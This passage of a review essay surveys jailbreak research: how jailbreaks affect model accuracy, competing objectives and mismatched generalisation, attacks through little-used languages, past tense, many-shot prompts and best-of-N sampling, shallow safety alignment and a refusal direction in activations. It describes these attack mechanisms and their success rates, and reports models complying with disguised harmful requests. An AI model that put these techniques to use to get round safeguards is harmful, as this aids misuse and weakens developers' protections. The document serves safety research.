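PAIR's poor result is surprising, because it was one of the few attacks that held up under StrongREJECT's scoring. The difference may come from the type of question. A reworded request for a misleading article can still produce a useful one, because many different articles would do, but a maths problem has a single answer, and a rewording that changes or buries one number ruins it. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and also ran a version of PAIR that told the attacker model not to change the question.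 Maths tests probably overstate how much rewording worsens answers to open-ended requests, while StrongREJECT probably understates the effect wherever accuracy matters.

### The same question on stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to test whether more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. For most attacks, the loss was similarly high at all three sizes.

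In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers reported the opposite for their company's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults, or from expert testers, including those at the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The rest came from published papers. Nineteen of the 28 use some kind of cipher or encoding.

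The five benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the biology part of WMDP, two sets on laboratory work called ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, and the text questions from a virology test. All were multiple-choice. Since the questions were harmless, the researchers had no need to train refusals and simply compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

$$\text{relative loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

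This measure is nearly the same as the jailbreak tax, except that both accuracies are calculated over all the questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer, such as requesting an explanation first, and kept the best score. They did the same for the unjailbroken model.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, averaged over the jailbreaks, and relative loss, averaged over all five benchmarks. The losses are calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published.

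| Model | GPQA, no jailbreak | GPQA, jailbroken | Average loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The average loss from jailbreaking fell from 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested caused almost no loss for Opus 4.6 at this setting.

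Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from a single benchmark. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 24.5% on CloningScenarios and between 0% and 6.3% on each of the others, so without CloningScenarios the average would be about 3.5%. Every model's score on that benchmark without a jailbreak is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. Opus 4.6 apparently got 32 of them right without a jailbreak, so its score had a lot of room to drop.

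A jailbroken model's accuracy matters more for risk than the percentage it lost to the jailbreak. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark. Even if it had lost as large a share of its accuracy on GPQA as Haiku 4.5 did, it would still have answered about 56% of the questions correctly, against 39% for jailbroken Haiku. So even if jailbreaks had reduced every model's accuracy by the same percentage, jailbroken answers would still have got better as models improved.

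### Why stronger models lose less

When a jailbreak disguises a request, the model has to decode it before answering, and weaker models often fail to do so. Zhu and colleagues checked the transcripts of three models on GPQA and found that successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks that used no cipher, such as role-play, needed little decoding. The performance loss they caused dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% from then on.

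Jailbreaks that added more text to the question also caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This relationship held among ciphers and among other attacks separately. After accounting for length, the researchers detected no effect from how unusual the text looked.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. To measure how much reasoning a benchmark requires, the researchers compared a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it reasoned first. Reasoning first raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on the WMDP biology questions and about 25 on GPQA. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA.

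A likely explanation is that recalling a fact takes one step, while a reasoned answer takes many, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the disguise uses up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, but they didn't test this. They cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

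The evidence here is thin, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from only five benchmarks. Among the more capable models, ranking the benchmarks by how much reasoning they need gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss, but Haiku 4.5 lost heavily on every benchmark. Extra thinking also weakened the pattern, cutting Opus 4.6's loss on GPQA, the benchmark that needs the most reasoning, from 17.5% to 5.5%.

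### Longer tasks

People who misuse a model may want it to carry out a project that involves many steps of searching for information and using tools. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. The agent delegated parts of the work to other agents, and it scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks it lost 40.0% of that score on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost 8–15%.

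Small errors can build up to a loss of this size. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of success at each step from 99% to 97%. The chance of completing the whole task then falls from 82% to 54%, a loss of about a third.

The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers wanted the agents to keep to the disguise throughout, but under the cipher attacks the agents did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, depending on the cipher. Agents that kept to it throughout might have done worse. But the researchers adapted the attacks from chat settings in only one of many possible ways, so a more skilled attacker might have lost less.

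Other studies of agents have mixed results. Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a 2024 test of harmful tasks for agents, found little loss of ability in jailbroken agents, though this result covers only one jailbreak and language models graded part of the work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises a study of coding agents in which attacks succeeded about 75% of the time on projects with several files, but at most a third of the outputs ran as written. Code that doesn't run may need only a small repair, so that study doesn't measure how much ability the agents lost.

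### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies tested different ranges of capability, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether capability reduces the tax. On WMDP's biology questions, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Anthropic's study, scored 82.2%. The comparison is rough because the studies prompted their models differently, but the decline that Zhu and colleagues describe begins around the capability level of the largest Llama model.

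The two studies also used different attacks. Every jailbreak in Anthropic's study applies a fixed template, whereas PAIR and TAP, which caused some of the largest losses in the 2025 study, have another model rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting drops information from the question, a more capable target can't recover it. Zhu and colleagues didn't test those attacks, so their results don't show that PAIR causes only small losses on Opus 4.6.

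Anthropic's researchers tested only Anthropic's models, and they ask for replications on other model families. They recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers when arguing that it is safe to release. This removes an argument Anthropic might otherwise have used, but a developer also gains from showing that its models are capable. Outsiders can't rerun the whole experiment, because the paper withholds the full jailbreak templates to prevent misuse.

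Multiple-choice questions probably understate the loss in real misuse. In half of the ten ways of asking, the model reasoned about the disguised question and then saw the answer options in plain text, which could help it guess what a badly decoded question was about. Someone seeking a harmful procedure has no options to offer. The researchers also assume that losses on harmless biology carry over to harmful requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers that Anthropic now runs alongside its models, so the losses apply only if an attack works.

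Critics who say that jailbreak success mostly reflects degraded output are right about many attacks on older or weaker models. Souly and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues all found such degradation using different methods. The criticism applies less to the strongest models, at least for single questions and fixed templates. Fang and colleagues found that published attacks succeed less often on newer models, but the Anthropic study suggests that those that still succeed yield better answers, which can make them more dangerous.

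### Retained ability and added help

A jailbroken model can keep all its ability and still give an attacker nothing that was hard to get elsewhere. The jailbreak tax doesn't measure uplift, which is security researchers' term for help that an attacker couldn't easily get from other sources.

A dispute in June 2026 centered on this difference. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then correctly identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that exploited one of them.

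Anthropic argued that the output added nothing. In a statement carried by IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), it said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The Decoder reports that in later tests every model tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after about two weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but it was right to compare the output with what other public models can produce without a bypass, and researchers could do the same.

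To show that a jailbroken answer is useful, a paper would need to compare it with the answer the same model gives when nothing makes it refuse, and with what a weaker model or a web search provides. Few attack papers make either comparison. Researchers can make the first comparison on harmless questions, without handling dangerous material, by using the benchmarks that Nikolić and colleagues have published. The second comparison, which measures uplift, is harder because it requires someone who can tell a good harmful answer from a bad one.

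## Where safety training fails to carry over

Safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves most of its abilities in place, so jailbroken answers can be accurate. An explanation of jailbreaks has to account for why refusals hold on some inputs and fail on others. Most researchers still start from the explanation that Wei and colleagues proposed in July 2023, which attributes jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and set out to refine it by sorting the kinds of language that training covers. If later attacks only confirm the 2023 account, they add little to the understanding of why models fail.

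### The experiments of 2023

Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflict with its training to refuse. One of Wei and colleagues' attacks tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. Another attack forbids the wording that refusals normally use.

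To check this reasoning, the researchers changed one part of each attack and ran it again on GPT-4 with their 32 curated requests. The opening-phrase attack succeeded on 7 requests, but on only 2 when they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting. The attack that banned refusal wording succeeded on 8, but on none when they reversed its rules. The first drop could be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be.

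Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues wrote 32 requests in Base64, a standard code that turns data into plain letters and digits, and asked for answers in the same code. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave only one because it couldn't follow the code, and 29 of its responses were unclear.

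The researchers tried 30 attacks. The strongest combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 94% of the curated requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that they had not seen while designing their attacks, it succeeded 93% and 87% of the time, respectively.

Every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request framed as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

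### Why scale was not expected to help

Wei and colleagues argued that neither failure would disappear as models grew. For competing objectives, they pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method they took GPT-4 to follow. In outline, the objective is

$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\log \pi(\text{pretraining text}).$$

π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far π's outputs have drifted from π₀'s, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The weights β and γ set how much these two terms count. The reward trains the model to refuse, but the other two terms keep it close to a text predictor that had not learned to refuse. Adding data and parameters does not remove this conflict, and Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might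 have to bring human values into pretraining.

The argument shows that some pressure to comply remains, but not how often it leads a model to comply. Developers can reward refusal more heavily in training. The best role-play prompt worked on 97% of the curated requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, so better training weakened at least this attack.

Wei and colleagues argue that safety training suffers from mismatched generalisation: a larger model can read more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover all of them. In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably follow a simple letter-substitution cipher, and they guessed that GPT-5 might. Zhu and colleagues found that the stronger Claude models succeeded at decoding ciphers, which confirms that reading ability grows with capability. Their questions were harmless, so the result doesn't show that refusals lag behind.

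Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For instance, a filter won't detect a harmful request written in a code it can't decode.

### Little-used languages

In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach published the first large test of mismatched generalisation in natural language, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back and labelled them by hand. They sorted the languages by how much training text is available in each.

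| Language group | Success in a single language | Success in at least one of the group's four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Little text available | 16.0% to 53.1% | 79.0% |
| A moderate amount | 2.3% to 13.3% | 21.9% |
| A great deal | 0.6% to 6.5% | 11.0% |
| English, untranslated | 1.0% | – |

Refusals failed more often in languages with less text, as expected if the gap follows the coverage of safety training. The 79% also depends on having four tries, one in each language. If success in one language were independent of success in another, the four rates would combine to about 84%. The actual figure is close to that, so few requests seem to have been especially well protected.

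GPT-4's limited ability in some languages also limited the attack. In two of the least-covered languages, about two-thirds of the answers were unclear, often because the model only identified the language or translated the request. Later graders found that many of the answers counted as successes also had little useful content. Yong and colleagues attributed the failure of safety training to mismatched generalisation. They acknowledged that their experiment shows how the attack works but not why, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on.

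Yong and colleagues also reran some of the attacks from *Jailbroken*. The Base64 attack, which had succeeded on 34% of the curated requests on GPT-4 earlier in 2023, now succeeded on one of 520. The opening-phrase attack's success rate fell from 22% to 2.5%. The two studies used different requests, so the drops are only approximate, but they suspected that OpenAI had added protections against these attacks. If so, OpenAI took a few months to close the gaps that researchers had published, while a gap that Wei and colleagues had mentioned only in passing stayed open.

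### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found a gap in training data within ordinary English, which is less obvious than a missing language. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past, with up to 20 rewordings per request. They tested eight models, followed by two of OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. They also tried the future tense as a control. The table shows results for six of the ten models, with GPT-4 as the grader.

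| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

A stricter grader, Llama 3 70B, gave lower success rates, such as 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More tries raise the success rate, but they can't explain the whole effect, because a single past-tense rewording worked for 57% of requests on GPT-4o.

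The researchers then tested their explanation, which few attack papers do. If refusal failed because the training data lacked past-tense requests, adding some should fix it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%.

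The repair also made the model wrongly refuse more borderline but harmless requests. The share refused rose from 3% to 6% with the smaller amount of refusal data and to 22% with the larger, and it reached 61% when refusals made up 30% of the data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off. The experiment supports mismatched generalisation quite directly, since adding the missing examples closed the gap. The repair is narrow, however, because training on one rewording does not establish that the model will refuse requests reworded in another way.

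They also found that refusal training failed to carry over to another tense of the same language, which is puzzling because earlier work had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. They didn't test this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with Yong and colleagues' results unless the carry-over holds mainly for languages with plenty of text. The 2023 account predicts gaps wherever safety training has no coverage, but it doesn't give a way to predict which inputs a model will treat as covered.

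Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning often included the point that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the models then answered because the question was about history. Their judgement may be too lenient, since they did recognise the danger despite the unfamiliar input, though some questions about how people did harmful things in the past do deserve an answer. Many of the o1 answers were also general and of little use to an attacker.

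### Hundreds of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) studied the long-context attack, which puts many examples of compliance in the prompt. The attack became possible during 2023 as context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew longer. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. In one comparison of five models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, about 128 examples were enough for every model. The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final request if they were varied enough.

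The paper's main result is a formula. For n examples, the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer follows

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n)\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

A lower value means a harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting point, α sets how fast the examples take effect, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and C sets its height and α sets its slope.

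In this formula, a defence can raise the starting point, C, which multiplies the length of the attack, or lower the slope, α, which can put the attack out of reach. For a single request with K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5 (all invented figures), the harmful answer reaches a probability of about 61% when the right-hand side falls to 0.5, which takes 256 examples. If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 1,024 examples. If it halves α and leaves C alone, the attacker needs 65,536.

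Anil and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely when the prompt held no examples, but did not change the slope, the rate at which those answers became more likely as examples were added. Training the model specifically to resist the attack also failed once the prompt was long enough. In a family of models of different sizes, the larger ones had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples. This gives researchers a way to measure the problem described in the 2023 warning about scale.

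The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions after seeing examples. The researchers therefore suspect that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. If they are right, a developer can't remove the weakness without damaging an ability that customers want. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from a different company, so the curve isn't limited to 2023 models.

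In its plain form, the attack works only through a programming interface that accepts an invented conversation history. ChatGPT and Anthropic's own chat site did not allow this.

### Thousands of small variations

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that makes small random changes to how a request looks, such as its capitalization, sends the result, and repeats this until the model gives a harmful answer or a limit is reached. With up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, it got harmful answers to 89% of them from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unaltered, worked on 0.6% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

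The researchers read every response that their grader flagged, so these successes are more reliable than most. But they also counted partial answers as successes.

With 500 attempts, randomly changing the prompt got models to comply with 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the plain text did, depending on the model. But no particular change was the cause. When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful text prompt, it worked only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found no pattern that separated the prompts that worked from those that didn't. It seems that each change only slightly altered the odds that the model would comply, and that the attack succeeded by making many attempts.

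They also fitted a power law, this time to the success rate as a function of the number of attempts N:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}.$$

The curve, fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It resembles the law for many examples but probably has a different cause. In the long-context attack, each added example changes the odds of a single answer, whereas here each attempt is nearly independent and the curve's shape comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty.

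Suppose a third of requests have a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, a third have 1%, and a third have 0.1%. About 25% of requests will have broken after 10 attempts, 58% after 100, and 88% after 1,000. The chance that any one request has broken rises quickly toward 100% once there have been enough attempts for its difficulty, but the average rises slowly because the harder requests need many more attempts.

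That makes the exact law less important than it looked. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each request at its first success, which probably distorted some estimates of the exponent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. It argues that difficulty across requests follows a log-normal distribution, and that the apparent acceleration at very large numbers of attempts may come from the datasets containing few requests. A forecast over ten times as many attempts has worked, but a forecast over a thousand times as many would depend on which distribution is right.

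### Which gaps have closed

Developers have been good at closing the gaps that researchers describe, as they did with the Base64 attack and Claude's role-play. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GCG suffixes made for another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt also did much worse on newer models, though not all failed.

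Low success rates in some recent tests don't show that these gaps have closed. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model than most of those above, Nguyen and colleagues found that under strict grading the translation attack never succeeded and a prompt with 20 examples of compliance succeeded on 2% of requests. The translation attack may have failed because a model with eight billion parameters answers badly in little-used languages, so a stronger model could still be vulnerable. Twenty examples is also far fewer than the 128 or so that worked in 2024, so a longer prompt could still succeed.

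Closing gaps one at a time may not protect a model against combined attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed together, and presents its compound attacks as support for mismatched generalisation. Combined attacks also did best in the 2023 results.

Anthropic's strongest models now get much of their protection against ciphers from separate classifiers rather than from being taught to refuse. The past-tense paper tested models from 2024 and earlier, so its results don't show whether 2026 models still have the gap.

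### Improbable or gone

Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to give them. Nguyen and colleagues, who got harmful answers from Llama 2 by repeating plain requests enough times, call this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". If training removed the ability, no input could bring it back.

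To test whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only suppressed it, researchers can compare the jailbroken model with a control, a similar model that never saw the harmful material. If safety training had removed the ability, the jailbroken model would do no better than the control, and teaching it the material again would take about as long as teaching the control. If training had only suppressed the ability, the jailbroken model would do much better than the control, and a little fine-tuning would bring the ability back. A jailbreak success rate above zero isn't enough to tell the two apart, because a language model gives almost every possible next word some probability and so could in principle produce any text, including instructions it never learned.

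Existing evidence mostly suggests that safety training suppresses harmful abilities rather than removing them. The models in Nikolić and colleagues' study regained nearly all their accuracy once they stopped refusing, but they had been refusing harmless questions, so the result applies to dangerous knowledge only by analogy. The unchanged slopes in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* also suggest suppression, since training made the harmful answer less likely at the start but left intact the ability that examples bring out.

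Work on small models gives weak evidence about where in a model safety training takes effect. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned to refuse a simple copying task carried out the refusal mainly in their last two layers, as though training had added a switch near the output. Refusing to copy is very different from a chat model's refusal of a dangerous request, so studies of shallow alignment and the refusal direction are more directly relevant.

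After 10,000 attempts, 22% of the requests had still not produced a successful jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these are harder to interpret. If every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, 10,000 failures in a row mean that chance is probably below 0.03%, but it could still be above zero. Repeated sampling can therefore show that an ability survives safety training, but not that it is gone.

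### How much the 2023 account foresaw

Mismatched generalisation is easy to confirm, because almost any disguise that works can be classed as an example of it. It counts as a prediction only where it identified a gap before anyone measured it, as it did with translation. Three months before Yong and colleagues tried translation on GPT-4, *Jailbroken* listed it among the disguises that might work. Their paper added the size of the effect and its link to the amount of text in each language, but no new reason for the failure.

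Given the 2023 account, it is less surprising that some rewording got past safety training than that the past tense did. Nothing in that account singles out tense, and the fact that refusals carry over between languages would have suggested that they also carry over between tenses. The paper's most useful part is the fine-tuning experiment, which tested the cause of the failure and measured the drawbacks of the fix.

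*Many-shot Jailbreaking* is harder to classify. The idea of leading a model by example wasn't new, since one of the 30 attacks in the 2023 results, labelled as few-shot, succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. If missing data were the whole cause, training on the attack should have closed the gap, as it did for tense, but here it only made attackers write longer prompts. The weakness behaves more like competing objectives, with the model's tendency to continue a pattern conflicting with its training to refuse. The distinction between the starting point and the slope, meaning how quickly added examples weaken refusal, gives developers a target that neither 2023 label supplies.

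Repeated sampling draws least on the earlier work. Wei and colleagues mostly made the model's output deterministic, so each prompt gave one answer, which they scored as a successful jailbreak or not. They used random sampling only to check that their best attacks still worked. Treating refusal as a probability changes what a safety claim means, because a model that refuses a request once may comply on the five-hundredth try.

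By this count, the 2023 account anticipated almost all of one of the four findings and parts of two others. The new findings in 2024 came mainly from measurement and from testing causes, and little from finding new ways to disguise requests. The compound attacks of 2026 return to a result already in the 2023 tables, which suggests that researchers now learn very little from using new attacks to confirm mismatched generalisation.

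## What attacks showed about refusal inside the model

Wei and colleagues inferred the causes of jailbreaks by changing prompts and seeing which ones GPT-4 answered. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also measure what safety training changed inside it. Two papers from June 2024 did this, and much of the later work on why refusals break builds on one or the other. The papers are also relevant to whether attack research is still useful, because if attacks produced these explanations, new attacks might produce others.

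### The opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, set out to find where in a response safety training has its effect. They compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the base versions, which had received no safety training. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The researchers then went through each answer token by token, gave both versions the request and the answer so far, and compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

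$$D_k = \sum_{w} P_{\text{chat}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(w)}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

The sum is over every token w that could come at position k, and the result is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. Suppose the only choice is between a refusing word and a helpful one. If the chat model gives the refusing word a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If the chat model gives it 50% and the base model gives it 45%, the divergence is about 0.005.

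In both pairs, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals start in very few ways. The Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and the Gemma model opened with a single phrase on 96.7%. To test these phrases, the researchers put them at the start of the base models' answers. The base Llama model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the base Gemma model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow a refusal, so safety training could make them look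 safe just by making the opening phrase more likely.

Neither stage of ordinary safety training trains the model to do more than that. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model only on its own responses. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing after one.

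The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training cuts the first probability from 50% to 0.05% but leaves the second at 20%. The chance of the whole answer drops from 10% to 0.01%, and the model passes ordinary tests. But an attacker who gets the model to produce the first token still has a 20% chance of getting the rest.

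This explains several families of attack. Some interfaces let a user write the beginning of the model's answer. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Repeated sampling sometimes produces an opening that isn't a refusal, and the model continues from there. The account also covers Wei and colleagues' opening-phrase attack, which they had attributed to competing objectives. It is less useful for ciphers and translation, because it doesn't explain why a disguised request fails to trigger the refusing phrase.

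The same account explains why a little further training can undo a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few steps. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, much larger for the first five tokens than for the rest. The share of harmful answers ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

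### Training past the opening

If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests, often with responses that began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then refused. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training, as judged by GPT-4.

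| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model slightly less useful. It won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% before retraining.

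The repair worked best on the attack that most resembled its training data. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, which suggests either that the training didn't go deep enough or that suffixes do something besides changing the opening. The experiment tested only one model, from 2023, and the retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Qi and colleagues say attacks adapted to the new training might beat it.

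Later work mostly supports the finding but makes it less absolute. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, and compared a standard training method with its own staged one. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. So ordinary training has some effect deep into an answer, and developers can increase it. The staged method also made models more resistant to attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the answer.

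The weakness may be that models detect harm but fail to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the formatting markers that normally open a model's turn, inserted them partway through an answer, and examined the model's internal state there. As answers grew longer, the state at the markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly, while the state at ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. The model apparently registered the harm more and more clearly as it kept writing.

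### A direction for refusal

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many suspect that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal.

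They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations a(x) just after each instruction, averaged each set and subtracted:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} a(x)$$

H is the set of harmful instructions and S is the set of harmless ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be the difference between them, (4, 0). The calculation gives one candidate for r at each layer and token position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

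They did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the part of the activations that lay along r, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change, this is stronger evidence that r affects refusal than a correlation would be.

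Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a general knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school-level maths. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse. The result fits the view that safety training suppresses abilities without removing them, this time in models that had been refusing harmful requests.

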